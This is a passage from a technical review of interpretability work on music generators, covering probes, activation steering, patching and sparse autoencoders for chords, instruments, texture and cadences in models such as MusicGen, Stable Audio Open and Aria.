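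Some of the failure may have other causes. Ordinary songs mix major and minor chords, and very few keep to diminished or augmented ones for a whole clip, so steering towards these qualities works against what MusicGen has learned. The chord-recognition program may also contribute, since many such programs name only major and minor chords. If this one did, half the targets could never count as correct, and the score would be 35.0% out of a possible 50%. Separate results for each quality would show whether steering failed for all of them or only for the rarer ones.

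Text prompts help with notes but hardly at all with chord quality. Combining text with steering lowered the audio score for chords from 35.0% to 33.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggested that this happened because the text pushes the music in the wrong direction, but a drop this small could be chance.

### The cost to the music

Zhao and colleagues used CLAP, a network that scores how well audio matches text, to measure how closely the generated clips follow the prompt. Unsteered MusicGen scores 0.332. Steering towards notes lowers the score to 0.315 at the weakest setting and 0.303 at the strongest, a drop of 0.029, which is slightly more than the 0.02 given in the abstract. When steering towards chord qualities, the score stays between 0.319 and 0.326.

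They also used a Fréchet distance to measure how far steering moved a set of clips from MusicGen's normal output. The distance grew from 0.113 to 0.180 for notes and from 0.116 to 0.119 for chord quality. The small increase for chord quality is unimpressive because that steering had little effect. The reference was MusicGen's own unsteered music, so a larger distance shows that the music changed, not necessarily that it got worse.

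Much of the method's refinement aimed to limit the damage. When Zhao and colleagues added the vectors equally at all 48 layers and at every step, a probe found the target in 96.4% of clips, but the CLAP score fell to 0.155 and the distance rose to 0.599. The added vectors accumulate across the layers, so the later layers receive activations far from any they normally process. Applying the same vectors at 30% of steps lowered the probe's detection rate to 69.7% and restored CLAP to 0.306. Steering only the eight layers with the best probes gave similar results, 67.8% and 0.291.

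Steering two properties at once lowered CLAP further. In pairs drawn from notes, chord qualities and intervals, the strongest setting had success rates of 92.0% for notes and 39.0% for chord quality, both scored with probes, while CLAP fell to 0.133 and 0.167. Both success rates are higher than with one property alone. Zhao and colleagues proposed that combined steering makes the music stop matching the prompt and become less varied, which makes it easier for the probes to classify. If so, the extra 5 points for chord quality do not mean better control of harmony.

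A small listening test gave more favourable results. Twelve people, with an average of 9.6 years of musical experience, gave each clip a single rating for both sound quality and how well it matched the requested property. Average ratings rose from 59.7 without steering to 73.5 with the full method for clips meant to have a certain chord quality, and from 57.1 to 72.9 for clips meant to feature a certain note. Chord steering thus improved the ratings almost as much as note steering, although it was far less successful by every other measure. The test can't show that listeners heard the intended chords, because it used only two examples for each property and the ratings combined sound quality with control.

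Steering towards a key, using probes trained on real music, worked better than steering towards a chord quality. At full strength, a probe classified 61.9% of clips as being in the target key, though the CLAP score fell to 0.247. This is consistent with the derivation, because each key has a fixed set of notes that a single vector can favour, while a chord quality such as "major" does not. Steering towards individual chords, such as C minor, would test this explanation, since they also have fixed notes and should therefore respond more like notes and keys than like chord qualities.

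## Instruments in MusicGen and Stable Audio Open

Linear probes and steering should work better for instruments than for chord qualities, because a single direction can represent a violin whatever notes it plays. But a successful probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany the violin rather than the violin itself.

### What an instrument probe detects

An instrument probe may have to name the instrument in a solo recording, where the start and overtones of every note are clear, or detect a piano in a full mix, where other parts cover many of these details. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

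In both cases, as with Jukebox's tags, a probe can use genre or register as a proxy for the instrument. Adding an instrument also makes a mix louder and denser, so a piano probe may respond to loudness or to the number of parts. How much these shortcuts can help depends on which clips the probe has to tell apart.

| Clips to tell apart | Genre | Register | Loudness and number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
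| Different recordings, with and without the instrument | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| One mix, with and without the instrument | Same | Differs | Differs |
| One mix, with the instrument or with another playing the same notes equally loudly | Same | Same | Same |
| Solo notes at the same pitches and loudness | None | Same | Same |

### One probe per attention head

Koo and colleagues made mixes with and without one instrument from MUSDB and MoisesDB, two collections of multi-track recordings that keep each part in a separate file called a stem. They removed the passages where the target instrument was silent, then mixed each remaining passage twice, once with the instrument's stem and once without it. Both classes therefore contain the same songs, so the probe cannot use genre to tell them apart. They cut the mixes into three-second clips and fitted a logistic-regression probe to each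 of the 1,536 attention heads in the large MusicGen (48 layers of 32 heads).

*SMITIN* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) uses such probes to steer MusicGen. It creates its positive clips by adding a stem from one recording to a mix from another. The best head reached 94.3% accuracy for drums, 89.1% for bass, 81.8% for guitar and 75.3% for piano, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the stems and mixes are paired at random, the added part will often be out of time or in the wrong key. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the clash, and steering along its direction might then encourage clashes.

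Accuracy varied widely between heads in the same layer, and a different subset of heads did best for each instrument. Koo and colleagues suggested that MusicGen's training data may explain why guitar and piano were harder than drums and bass. Acoustics may also explain it, because drums and bass each occupy a largely separate part of the spectrum, whereas guitar and piano overlap with each other and with the voice.

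Loudness alone probably can't explain these scores. If a mix has four unrelated stems of equal power, removing one lowers the level by 10 log₁₀(4/3), or about 1.2 decibels. If the loudness of the clips otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 3 decibels, the best loudness threshold classifies only 58% of clips correctly. The number of parts is a more serious alternative explanation. One could test it by running the piano probe on clips with the guitar removed instead of the piano. Removing the guitar should change the probe's output if it detects dense mixes, but not if it detects pianos.

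The heads also compare well with a network trained specifically to recognise instruments. On MUSDB, the best heads of the large MusicGen and the specialised network both reached 95.1% for drums. The network scored higher on vocals (97.8% against 92.8%) and on the mixed category "other" (93.2% against 85.7%). MusicGen's size hardly mattered, since the smallest version scored 95.0% for drums. These scores are slightly too high because Koo and colleagues picked the best of several hundred or more heads for each instrument, but each head provides only 64 numbers.

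### Steering the heads and deciding when to stop

If *z* is a head's output and *θ* its probe's weights, *SMITIN* replaces the output with

z′ = z + α w σ θ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of θ · z over the probing clips, and α is the overall strength, usually 5. If θ has length 1 and *w* is 1, the head therefore moves by five standard deviations along the probe's direction, far outside the range that real music normally produces. The weight *w* depends on the probe's accuracy:

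w = ((accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy))³.

The best head gets a weight of 1, and a head halfway between the worst and the best gets 1/8. Koo and colleagues applied the change at every fifth time step, which is ten times per second of music.

To decide when to stop, they monitored the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each step, each probe gives a probability that the instrument is present, and the rule compares the median of these probabilities with a threshold. The threshold is the median training accuracy of the 16 probes minus the standard deviation of their accuracies.

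Steering continues while the median probability is below the threshold of 0.78. Each new weight is the old one times 1 − Δ, where Δ is the change in the median since the last intervention. For example, the weights shrink by 15% if the median rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and they grow if it falls. Steering stops once the median reaches the threshold and resumes at its initial strength if the median later drops below it.

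The threshold compares a probe's accuracy with the probabilities it gives, which are different quantities. A probe can be right 80% of the time while giving probabilities near 0.6 or near 0.99, depending on how strongly the fitting procedure limits its weights. The rule may therefore stop too early for one instrument and too late for another, even if their probes are equally accurate.

### Results for four instruments

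In the main test, MusicGen received three seconds of music without the target instrument and continued it. Koo and colleagues generated 1,000 pieces of 30 seconds for each setting. Their Success Rate is the share of time steps at which the median probability exceeded the threshold. The last column gives a Fréchet distance to real multi-track music.

| Method | Drums | Bass | Guitar | Piano | Average | Distance |
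|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.5% | 13.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.319 |
| Text prompt to add the instrument | 16.6% | 27.4% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.350 |
| Constant steering of 64 heads at every step | 21.3% | 76.0% | 17.2% | 85.2% | 49.9% | 0.420 |
| *SMITIN*, with the stop rule | 20.6% | 30.4% | 33.8% | 8.7% | 23.3% | 0.336 |

The stop rule keeps the music closer to real recordings but reduces the average effect by more than half. When MusicGen generated music from text descriptions instead, *SMITIN* averaged 29.7%, about the same as adding the instrument to the prompt (30.8%). Doubling α raised *SMITIN*'s average to 39.5%.

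The most accurate heads did not control the instrument by themselves. When Koo and colleagues steered the best heads with equal weight, the average Success Rate was 13.8% with 16 heads and 54.1% with 1,024. Steering more heads also makes a larger total change, so the comparison doesn't show how much each head contributes. Steering 16 accurate heads and, separately, 16 inaccurate ones with equal strength would show whether probe accuracy identifies the heads that control the instrument.

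They also steered with the difference between the average activations of the two classes. This raised the average Success Rate from 23.3% to 27.8%, but the output was slightly further from real music. The higher Success Rate agrees with the argument that a probe's weights can include corrections for noise that make them a poor steering direction. The gain came mainly from bass, which rose from 30.4% to 48.6%, while drums fell from 20.6% to 17.0%.

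### Outside recognisers and listeners

The Success Rate is circular, because the same kind of probe is used to set the direction, stop the steering and score the result. Koo and colleagues took each head's reading before changing that head, but vectors added in lower layers or at earlier steps can still affect the reading. They therefore compared the Success Rate with four outside recognisers and with human listeners on 1,280 ten-second clips, each rated by at least three people. The table gives rank correlations with the Success Rate.

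| Judge | Drums | Bass | Guitar | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAMNet, trained on other data | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| PaSST, trained on other data | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Classifier on CLAP features, trained on the probes' data | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ConvNeXt, trained on the probes' data | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Listeners | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The recognisers trained on the same clips as the probes could rely on the same shortcuts, so their agreement with the probes is weaker evidence. This matters most for piano, where they agree with the probes much more than YAMNet, PaSST or the listeners do. The 85.2% for piano under constant steering is therefore the least reliable figure in the results, although it is the highest. For drums, all five judges agree with the probes.

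The probes also did not detect some instruments that listeners reported. In the continuation test, bass clips with a below-median Success Rate averaged 6%, but listeners reported bass in them 48% of the time. The probes may have missed quiet bass lines, or listeners may have assumed a bass because most popular music has one.

These correlations pool clips from all four methods, including unsteered clips in which MusicGen happened to add the instrument. They support the Success Rate as a measure of whether the instrument is present, but they don't measure the size of the steering effect. That would require knowing how often listeners heard the target instrument with each method, and Koo and colleagues broke the ratings down by method only for sound quality. In the continuation test, listeners rated the sound quality of *SMITIN* 3.34 out of 5, unsteered music 3.35 and constant steering 3.28,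 a difference within the margin of error. The stop rule helped more clearly in text-to-music generation, where the score was 3.80 with it and 3.55 with constant steering.

### Steering in the opposite direction

If a direction represents an instrument, subtracting it should remove the instrument. Koo and colleagues tested this with α = −10 on music that already contained the target instrument, and measured the share of time steps at which the median probability fell below 0.5. *SMITIN* raised this share from 14.1% to 79.9% for guitar and from 31.6% to 78.4% for piano. Prompts such as "remove" followed by the instrument's name had little effect.

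For drums the share rose only from 2.2% to 9.1%, and for bass it fell from 16.2% to 5.1%. Constant steering against the bass direction lowered the bass share to 0.04%, so the probes detected bass almost all the time. Adding the bass direction had also made the probes detect more bass, so the direction can't be a simple control for the amount of bass. Steering may have pushed the heads so far out of their normal range that later layers responded in an unrelated way.

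### Decoding MusicGen's layers into sound

*Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models* (Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues, 2024) converts the output of intermediate layers to audio instead of probing it. It uses the DecoderLens, which skips the remaining layers and passes one layer's output directly to the codec's decoder. The study used 100 text prompts for each of four instruments (guitar, piano, trumpet and violin) and each of six genres, all from a single template. An outside classifier, again PaSST, ranked 527 sound labels for each clip, and the score was higher when labels for the requested instrument ranked near the top.

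In the small MusicGen, instruments were about equally recognisable from layer 0 to layer 19, then steadily more recognisable from layer 20 to layer 23. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues took this as a sign that MusicGen builds up the instrument gradually and that the last layers are crucial. But they also offered a different explanation, which is that many of the clips from early layers were distorted. The classifier gave electronic dance music high scores at most layers, perhaps because distortion resembles it. The last layer's output also differed greatly from every other layer's, and MusicGen was trained to turn only the last layer into sound.

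The late rise may therefore show when the activations reach a format that the decoder can use, and an instrument could be encoded much earlier in another format. Kanatas and colleagues fitted a separate MLP probe to each layer, and their results support this reading. In generators, the probes mostly performed best at middle depth on tasks other than key, chords and pitch. Their models were processing finished recordings, though, so the layers might behave differently during generation from text. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues proposed training a linear map from each layer to the format of the last one, which would make the DecoderLens a fairer test.

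### Patching between prompts for different instruments

The same study also patched MusicGen between prompts that differed in the instrument. While MusicGen generated from a guitar prompt, for example, Vélez Vásquez and colleagues replaced the output of one component with its average over 100 piano prompts. Each layer of MusicGen has three such components, namely self-attention over the audio so far, cross-attention to the text prompt, and an MLP. This gave 72 possible patches in the small model. They scored each patch by

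log(odds of guitar before / odds of guitar after) − log(odds of piano before / odds of piano after),

with odds from the outside classifier.

Replacing MLP outputs gave positive scores throughout the network, with the strongest effect in the last layer and the weakest in the first. Replacing attention outputs gave mostly negative scores. A gentler version subtracted the average for guitar and added the average for piano, which preserved what was specific to each clip. This made the attention scores positive, but they stayed well below the MLP scores. The study localised the effect to the MLPs, but not to a small group of layers.

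The score rises when a patch removes the guitar as well as when it adds the piano. If the classifier's probability of guitar falls from 50% to 10% and its probability of piano stays at 2%, the score is log 9, or about 2.2, although no piano has appeared. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues reported the two effects separately and found that in nearly all versions of the experiment, the patches removed the original instrument fairly well but failed to introduce the new one.

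Damage to the sound could produce the same pattern. Replacing a component with an average discards everything specific to the clip, which may make any instrument harder to recognise. Two other results fit this explanation: inserting activations from genre prompts also weakened the instrument noticeably, although those prompts were not for any particular instrument, and every patch changed the classifier's other scores much more than an exact swap of one instrument for another would have. Replacing a guitar clip's MLP output with the average for guitar prompts would measure how much of the removal is due to damage.

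Vélez Vásquez and colleagues concluded that audio needs its own intervention techniques. They had patched whole clips, and suggested patching only certain frames instead. They also relied on a classifier that adds its own noise, and said the results varied so much between samples that it was hard to choose a representative set for a listening test.

### Probe weights in the residual stream

Other researchers add vectors to the residual stream rather than to single heads or components. *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025) fits a linear probe to MusicGen's residual stream and uses its weights, scaled to a vector *r* of length 1, as the steering direction:

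h′ = (h + αr)/(1 + α).

The search for the best strength covered α from 0.3 to 1. The division is meant to keep the vector's length constant, but it also shrinks the part of *h* at right angles to *r*, halving it at α = 1. Later layers rescale their inputs, which may partly compensate. Applying the division without adding *r* would be a useful control. Because the target is a genre, a successful result could include changes to the instruments without showing that the model has a separate direction for each one.

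*Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (2025) also tests whether activation steering can change specific musical attributes. Zhao and colleagues describe its controls as binary. Steering between two opposites is easier than steering towards one of many instruments, because the added vector must make that instrument more likely without also making similar ones more likely.

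*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* addresses this problem in Stable Audio Open, using linear probes for instruments, vocals and genre. Adding one probe's weight vector during generation mostly affected that probe's own property, and the effect carried over to varied text prompts. But the paper measured this selectivity with probes, and probe scores can change selectively even if the music doesn't change. Suppose the weight vectors for violin and cello both have length 1 and form an angle of 60 degrees. Adding twice the violin vector raises the violin probe's score at that layer by 2 and the cello probe's score by only 2 cos 60°, or 1, simply because the two vectors point in different directions.

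The effect was strongest when the vector was added at early layers. This could mean that early layers determine the instrument, but a vector added early also has more later layers to affect. In a diffusion model, each denoising step passes its result to the next, so a change at any layer can influence every layer at the following step. This effect was also measured with the probes, so researchers should repeat the layer comparison with an outside recogniser.

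The study's check with an independent audio-language model gave stronger evidence for suppressing instruments than for adding them, but suppression is also an easier test to pass. Many kinds of disruption from a steering vector can make a violin unrecognisable, whereas adding a violin requires the model to produce a particular sound. Evidence that a vector suppresses an instrument therefore needs to include comparisons with random vectors of the same length and with the vector's effect on other instruments.

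### Where the prompt's instrument enters a diffusion model

Activation patching has located instrument control in diffusion models more precisely than in MusicGen. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, studied three such models, including Stable Audio Open. They took captions of real music and changed one word, for example "violin" to "trumpet". They then generated from the trumpet caption but gave one cross-attention layer the information from the violin caption. A layer's impact is

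(patched − trumpet)/(violin − trumpet),

where each term is the similarity of the resulting audio to the word "violin", according to an outside model that compares sound with text. If the similarity is 0.20 with the trumpet caption, 0.40 with the violin caption and 0.30 with the patch, the layer's impact is 0.5.

In Stable Audio Open, the average impact was 0.51 for layer 13, 0.22 for layer 12, 0.12 for layer 14 and below 0.10 for each of the other 21 layers. These averages also cover vocals, tempo, mood and genre, but the maps for single properties showed the same concentration. A layer's impact increases only when it adds the requested instrument, so damage to the original sound would not by itself produce a high impact.

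Steering experiments provided a second line of evidence. Staniszewski and colleagues computed the average difference between cross-attention outputs for prompts with and without a property, then added it during generation. For the same amount of change to the original audio, steering only layers 12 to 14 of Stable Audio Open produced more of the requested property than steering all 24 layers. Steering only the other 21 layers had almost no effect or, for some properties, the opposite effect.

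The listening test used Ace-Step, a newer model that showed the same kind of concentration in layers 7 and 8. The 32 listeners judged whether clips steered towards piano, female vocals or a different tempo showed the intended change without spoiling the music. They preferred steering at the two selected layers in 47% of comparisons and steering at all layers in 15%, and the rest were ties.

The result for layers 12 to 14 is compatible with the strong effect of probe directions at early layers of Stable Audio Open. Staniszewski and colleagues examined only cross-attention, the sole route by which text enters these models, not the residual stream, self-attention or feed-forward layers. They found where the word "violin" affects the music. A probe tests whether the activations indicate a violin, whatever the source of that information. A vector added at an early layer can also influence the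 computation in layers 12 to 14.

MusicGen also receives its text through cross-attention, but patching this component had little success. The two experiments also used different patching methods. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues replaced the finished cross-attention output with an average over many prompts. Staniszewski and colleagues replaced only the information from the text and let the current audio determine how the layer used it. Applying their method to MusicGen, which they consider feasible, would show whether its control over instruments is more spread out or whether averaging concealed a similar group of layers.

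## Texture, a property with few agreed labels

Instrument probes start from labels people can agree on, such as whether a recording contains a violin. Texture is harder to label because the number of parts, their density and their relation to one another (a melody with accompaniment, say, or independent lines) can each change while the others stay the same. This may be why there appears to be no published linear probe of texture in a general music generator such as Jukebox, MusicGen or Aria. The closest evidence comes from models with a separate code for texture or timbre, and from a method for finding features without labels.

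Definitions of texture also differ between papers. *Polyffusion* (2023), which describes a diffusion model for musical scores, treats texture as rhythmic information. *Structure-Aware Piano Accompaniment via Style Planning and Dataset-Aligned Pattern Retrieval* (2026) sorts accompaniments into families such as block chords, arpeggios and stride.

### What annotators and classifiers can agree on

The most detailed labels cover nine movements of early Mozart piano sonatas. *A Dataset of Symbolic Texture Annotations in Mozart Piano Sonatas* (Couturier, Bigo and Levé, 2022) describes each of 1,164 bars as a stack of layers. Each layer has a function (M for melodic, H for harmonic, S for static) and a number of voices. M1/HS1, for example, is a one-voice melody over a single voice that repeats a broken chord. One expert wrote the labels and two others reviewed them. The reviewers questioned 31%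 of the labels, and 22% changed as a result.

Couturier and colleagues also computed 62 descriptors of each bar from the score, such as the number of notes that start together, and used logistic regression to predict the labels from them. For each movement, they tested a model fitted to the other eight. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Element present in the bar | Logistic regression | Always answering "present" |
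|---|---|---|
| Melodic layer | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| Harmonic layer | 0.744 | 0.799 |
| Static layer | 0.616 | 0.599 |
| Voices moving in the same rhythm | 0.673 | 0.453 |
| Sustained notes | 0.669 | 0.193 |
| Scale motives | 0.363 | 0.332 |

Couturier and colleagues considered melody very well detected, but a classifier that always answers "present" scores higher, because 94.6% of the labels include a melodic layer. Rhythm and sustained notes are better targets for a probe. The dataset would suit Aria, but a linear probe on one activation per bar could memorise the labels of all 1,164 bars, so only its score on movements left out of training would be informative.

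Texture also correlates with other properties, even within these three sonatas. Harmonic layers occur in 84.4% of the labels in the slow movements and 58.2% in the others, so a probe could use tempo as a shortcut. In a mixed collection, it could also use instrument and genre.

In *Improving BERT for Symbolic Music Understanding Using Token Denoising and Pianoroll Prediction*, Wang and Su (2025) tested how well models could classify texture in Classical symphonies. Each label gives an instrument's role in a bar as melody, rhythm, harmony or a combination of these. Their models reached accuracies between 69.3% and 72.5%, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier system. However, these models were built to analyse music, not generate it. Wang and Su also retrained all the weights on the texture labels, so the scores don't show what the activations contained before that training.

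### Labels computed from the notes

Computed labels avoid disagreements between annotators but capture less. A pianist could play a bar of C major and a bar of G major, four beats each, as three-note chords on every beat or as an arpeggio with three notes per beat. A third version keeps the arpeggio and adds a melody above it, with one note from the chord on each beat.

| Version | Notes sounding at once | Notes per beat | Separate attacks per beat | Notes that start with another | Mozart notation |
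|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block chords | 3 | 3 | 1 | 100% | HS3hr |
| Arpeggio | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0% | HS1 |
| Arpeggio with melody | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% | M1/HS1 |

The chords are the same throughout, and the block chords and the arpeggio contain the same twelve notes per bar. If a layer marks only which notes are starting, its average over time is identical for these two versions, so no probe on that average can distinguish them. If it marks which notes are sounding, the average is three times as large for the block chords, so a probe could separate them by the amount of sound alone.

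The number of notes sounding is a poor test of whether a model represents texture, because it is a simple sum that a linear regression can compute from any layer that encodes the individual notes. The share of notes that start together is a better test, because a probe could predict it from averaged activations only if the layer already encoded which notes start together.

None of these numbers distinguishes a melody with accompaniment from two independent lines. If a freely moving line with three notes per beat replaced the arpeggio in the last version, every number in the table could stay the same. *METEOR* (2024), which describes a system for generating orchestral music, treats the track with the highest average pitch in each bar as the melody. This rule mislabels melodies in the bass, and a probe trained on its labels could succeed by detecting register. One could also count how often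 a part repeats its pattern of rises and falls from one beat to the next, since arpeggios repeat theirs much more often than independent lines do.

To study texture in an audio generator, researchers could synthesise the same chord progressions in every texture, on many instruments and at equal loudness. They would then test whether a probe classifies the texture correctly on instruments and progressions left out of its training data.

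### A model with separate codes for chords and texture

In *Learning Interpretable Representation for Controllable Polyphonic Music Generation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) separated texture from harmony without labelling the texture. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. Their model compresses eight beats of piano music into 256 numbers for the chords and another 256 for the texture.

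The separation comes from what each encoder receives. A rule-based program identifies the chord on each beat, and the chord encoder receives only these chords. The texture encoder receives the notes as an image, with pitch on one axis and time on the other. It detects the same small patterns at every pitch, each an octave high and one beat long, and then keeps only the strongest response from each group of four neighbouring pitch positions. This blurs the exact pitches, so the decoder needs the chord code to recover them.

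The training objective penalises information in either code, which discourages the model from storing the chords twice, but no term specifically penalises chord information in the texture code. Wang and colleagues cut about 1,000 pop songs into 66,000 segments. They trained the model on the segments from 90% of the songs, transposed into all twelve keys, and kept the rest for testing.

To test how well the chord and texture codes were separated, they altered the test pieces and measured how much each code changed. Transposing all the notes by a few semitones changed the chord code much more than the texture code. The texture code changed more as the transposition grew, so it probably retains some information about register. Halving the length of randomly chosen notes changed the texture code but not the chord code.

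A small change doesn't rule out chord information in the texture code, because a probe can give a small signal a large weight. If one number in the code were always 0.01 for major chords and −0.01 for minor ones, a linear probe could separate them perfectly. A chord probe on the texture code would have tested this directly, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

They also combined the chord code of one piece with the texture code of another. In their examples, the output followed the chords of the first piece and kept features of the second, such as the shape of its left-hand accompaniment. The decoder therefore uses the texture code, but it was built to depend on that code, so these examples are little evidence about how MusicGen or Aria handles texture.

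In a listening test, 36 people rated original pieces and versions with five other textures for creativity, naturalness and musicality. On average, the altered versions scored lower than the originals. The best of the five scored significantly higher than the original, but taking the highest of five ratings favours the altered versions. If all six versions were equally good and their ratings had random, normally distributed errors, the highest of the five would average 1.16 standard deviations above the original.

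### Leakage between codes

A probe can test whether a model separates two properties, such as timbre and pitch, by decoding one from the code meant for the other. If a probe can recover pitch class from a timbre code, pitch information has leaked into that code. *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues, 2026) examined three audio models meant to separate timbre from structure, which includes pitch and rhythm, but did not include texture among its tasks.

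They retrained SS-VQ-VAE, TS-DSAE and AFTER on the same 145-hour collection of synthetic music. They also trained a version of AFTER without its adversarial loss, a training term meant to help keep the two codes separate. The scores below come from linear probes on Wei and colleagues' SynTheory clips. "Change" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, when the probe receives both codes instead of only the intended one.

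| Model | Numbers in timbre and structure codes | Instrument from timbre code | Change | Pitch class from structure code | Change | Chord quality from structure code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-VQ-VAE | 1,024 and 1,024 | 98.2% | 0.2 | 40.1% | 31.8 | 46.2% | 31.1 |
| TS-DSAE | 16 and 16 | 28.6% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 3.4 | 24.3% | 6.6 |
| AFTER | 6 and 12 | 28.4% | 6.8 | 31.1% | 0.9 | 26.3% | 0.1 |
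| AFTER, no adversarial loss | 6 and 12 | 26.6% | 15.1 | 28.0% | 1.5 | 25.1% | 6.7 |
| Guessing | – | 1.1% | – | 8.3% | – | 25.0% | – |

Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues concluded that SS-VQ-VAE's timbre code carries substantial structural information. The large changes for pitch class and chord quality make this plausible. Removing the adversarial loss from AFTER more than doubled the change for instruments, which suggests that this loss keeps some timbre out of the structure code.

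However, joining the codes is an indirect test and can miss leakage. If both codes contained the same pitch information, adding the timbre code would not help, even though the leak would be complete. The probe may also have little room to improve. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues inferred from a change of 0.2 points that SS-VQ-VAE's structure code contains little timbre, but the probe already scored 98.2% and could gain at most 1.8 points.

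The test can also attribute a leak to the wrong code. Suppose one number in the structure code equals the pitch plus an offset that depends on the instrument, and the timbre code contains only that offset. A probe given both codes can subtract the offset and recover the pitch, so its accuracy rises even though the timbre code contains no pitch information. Fitting a pitch probe to the timbre code alone, and an instrument probe to the structure code alone, would show which code has the leak.

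The tempo results also show that a code's stability is a poor test of what it encodes. Time-stretching a recording hardly changed the timbre codes (cosine similarity of 0.96 or more, where 1 means the same direction). Yet adding the timbre code reduced the squared error in predicting tempo from 0.187 to 0.013 for TS-DSAE and from 0.496 to 0.018 for SS-VQ-VAE. Wang and colleagues' texture code could likewise change little when the chords change, and a probe could still decode the chords from it.

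### Finding features before naming them

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for texture without first defining it. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers then try to interpret each direction. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the latents of audio codecs in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, and related the results to pitch, loudness and timbre, but not texture. Singh, Cherep and Maes applied it to MusicGen's residual stream in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*.

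For an activation *x*, their autoencoder computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_e x + b_e)), x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

The vector *z* has 4 or 32 times as many numbers as *x*, but TopK sets all but the largest 32 or 100 to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction x̂. Each number in *z* is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction in the residual stream.

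Singh and colleagues trained autoencoders on five layers of each of the small and large MusicGen models, using about 160,000 clips. They discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the validation tracks. This left 4,697 features across all layers and settings, half of them from one autoencoder on layer 2 of the large model. The upper limit probably removes some texture features, such as one for melody with accompaniment, which would be active in far more than a quarter of popular songs.

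To name a feature, the researchers took the ten clips that activated it most strongly. Gemini, a general AI model that can process audio, proposed names for what the clips had in common. Separately, a set of music classifiers assigned tags, mainly for genre, mood and instrument. CLAP then scored how well each name matched the clips.

Only a few of the published examples concern texture. A feature the researchers named "Single Instrument, Single Note" responds to sustained single notes on different instruments. They suggested that it detects a basic unit of texture, but it might also respond to any sparse, steady sound. "Baroque Harpsichord" combines plucked strings with interweaving lines and also responds to Baroque string music. "Arpeggiated Electronic Music" shares four of its ten strongest clips with a "Synth Pop" feature in a later layer, so its name may describe a genre as much as a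 texture.

The names are best treated as guesses. Eighty participants listened to three clips per feature, chose the best of the suggested labels and rated their confidence. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for Gemini's names. The classifiers' tags are unlikely to identify a texture, since they mostly describe other properties. Participants heard only clips that activated the feature, so they could not judge whether a label was too broad. A stricter test would use the name to predict which new clips activate the feature. An arpeggio feature should activate for the arpeggio version of the C major and G major passage on several instruments, but not for the block chords. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) reuses the autoencoder to predict listeners' ratings, which doesn't require the names to be correct.

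To steer MusicGen, Singh and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream, scaled to the feature's highest activation in the clips that activated it most. They used the prompt "Simple melody" and measured with CLAP whether the output became more similar to those clips. It did for 15% to 35% of the features, depending on the autoencoder. If any increase in similarity counted as a success, random changes with no overall trend would succeed about half the time, so these shares are weak evidence that the features control the music.

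A listening test gave better evidence. Ten participants heard an example of the target and chose the closest match among unsteered music, music steered with the feature and music steered with a random vector of equal length. They chose the feature-steered music in 66 of 100 trials and each of the other two in 17. The features came from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so the test shows that some features can audibly change the music. Singh and colleagues did not report separate results for texture.

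In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia criticised naming features one at a time after training. Using MuQ and MusicFM, they trained three linked autoencoders on copies of the same music transposed by successive semitones, and tracked which feature replaced which as the pitch rose. A feature for C major should map to one for C♯ major, whereas a feature that does not depend on pitch should map to itself. Texture features and instrument features should both map to themselves. Rendering the same notes on different instruments would help separate them, because a texture feature should respond to an arpeggio whether a piano or a guitar plays it.

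## Key, mode and cadences in models that generate notes

Researchers who intervene on harmony in models that generate notes have mainly studied cadences, the short chord sequences that close a phrase, because they create a strong expectation about the next chord. In A major, the chord on the fifth step of the scale (V, or E major) usually leads to A major (I). In a deceptive cadence, it surprises the listener by moving to F♯ minor (vi) instead.

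### One lowered note

Silberschein and colleagues cut Bach chorales off at the end of a V chord and made a second version of each with one note lowered by a semitone. In A major, the V chord is E, G♯ and B, and lowering the G♯ to G turns it into E minor. The G♯ tends to rise to the A a semitone above it, so the edit weakens the pull towards the A major chord.

There were 184 pairs from major chorales and 91 from minor ones, and Aria continued every prompt three times. In the major chorales, the edit lowered the share of continuations that moved to the I chord from 87.5% to 51.4%, and many of the others moved to vi. The standard error of the 51.4% figure is less than 4 percentage points, even if only the 184 prompts count as independent. In the minor chorales, about 60% of the unedited prompts led to the home chord, and the edit lowered this share substantially too.

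Half of the edited major prompts still led to I, so Aria's choice of chord depends strongly on one note but also on the rest of the prompt.

### When the change reaches the last token

Silberschein and colleagues tested where in the network the edit takes effect by patching the last token's activation from the edited prompt into the unedited one, one layer at a time. The two prompts normally end with the same note-length token, so information about the lowered note has to come from an earlier position. Patching had little effect at layers 0 to 5, began to matter around layer 6 and had a larger effect at later layers, as it must near the output.

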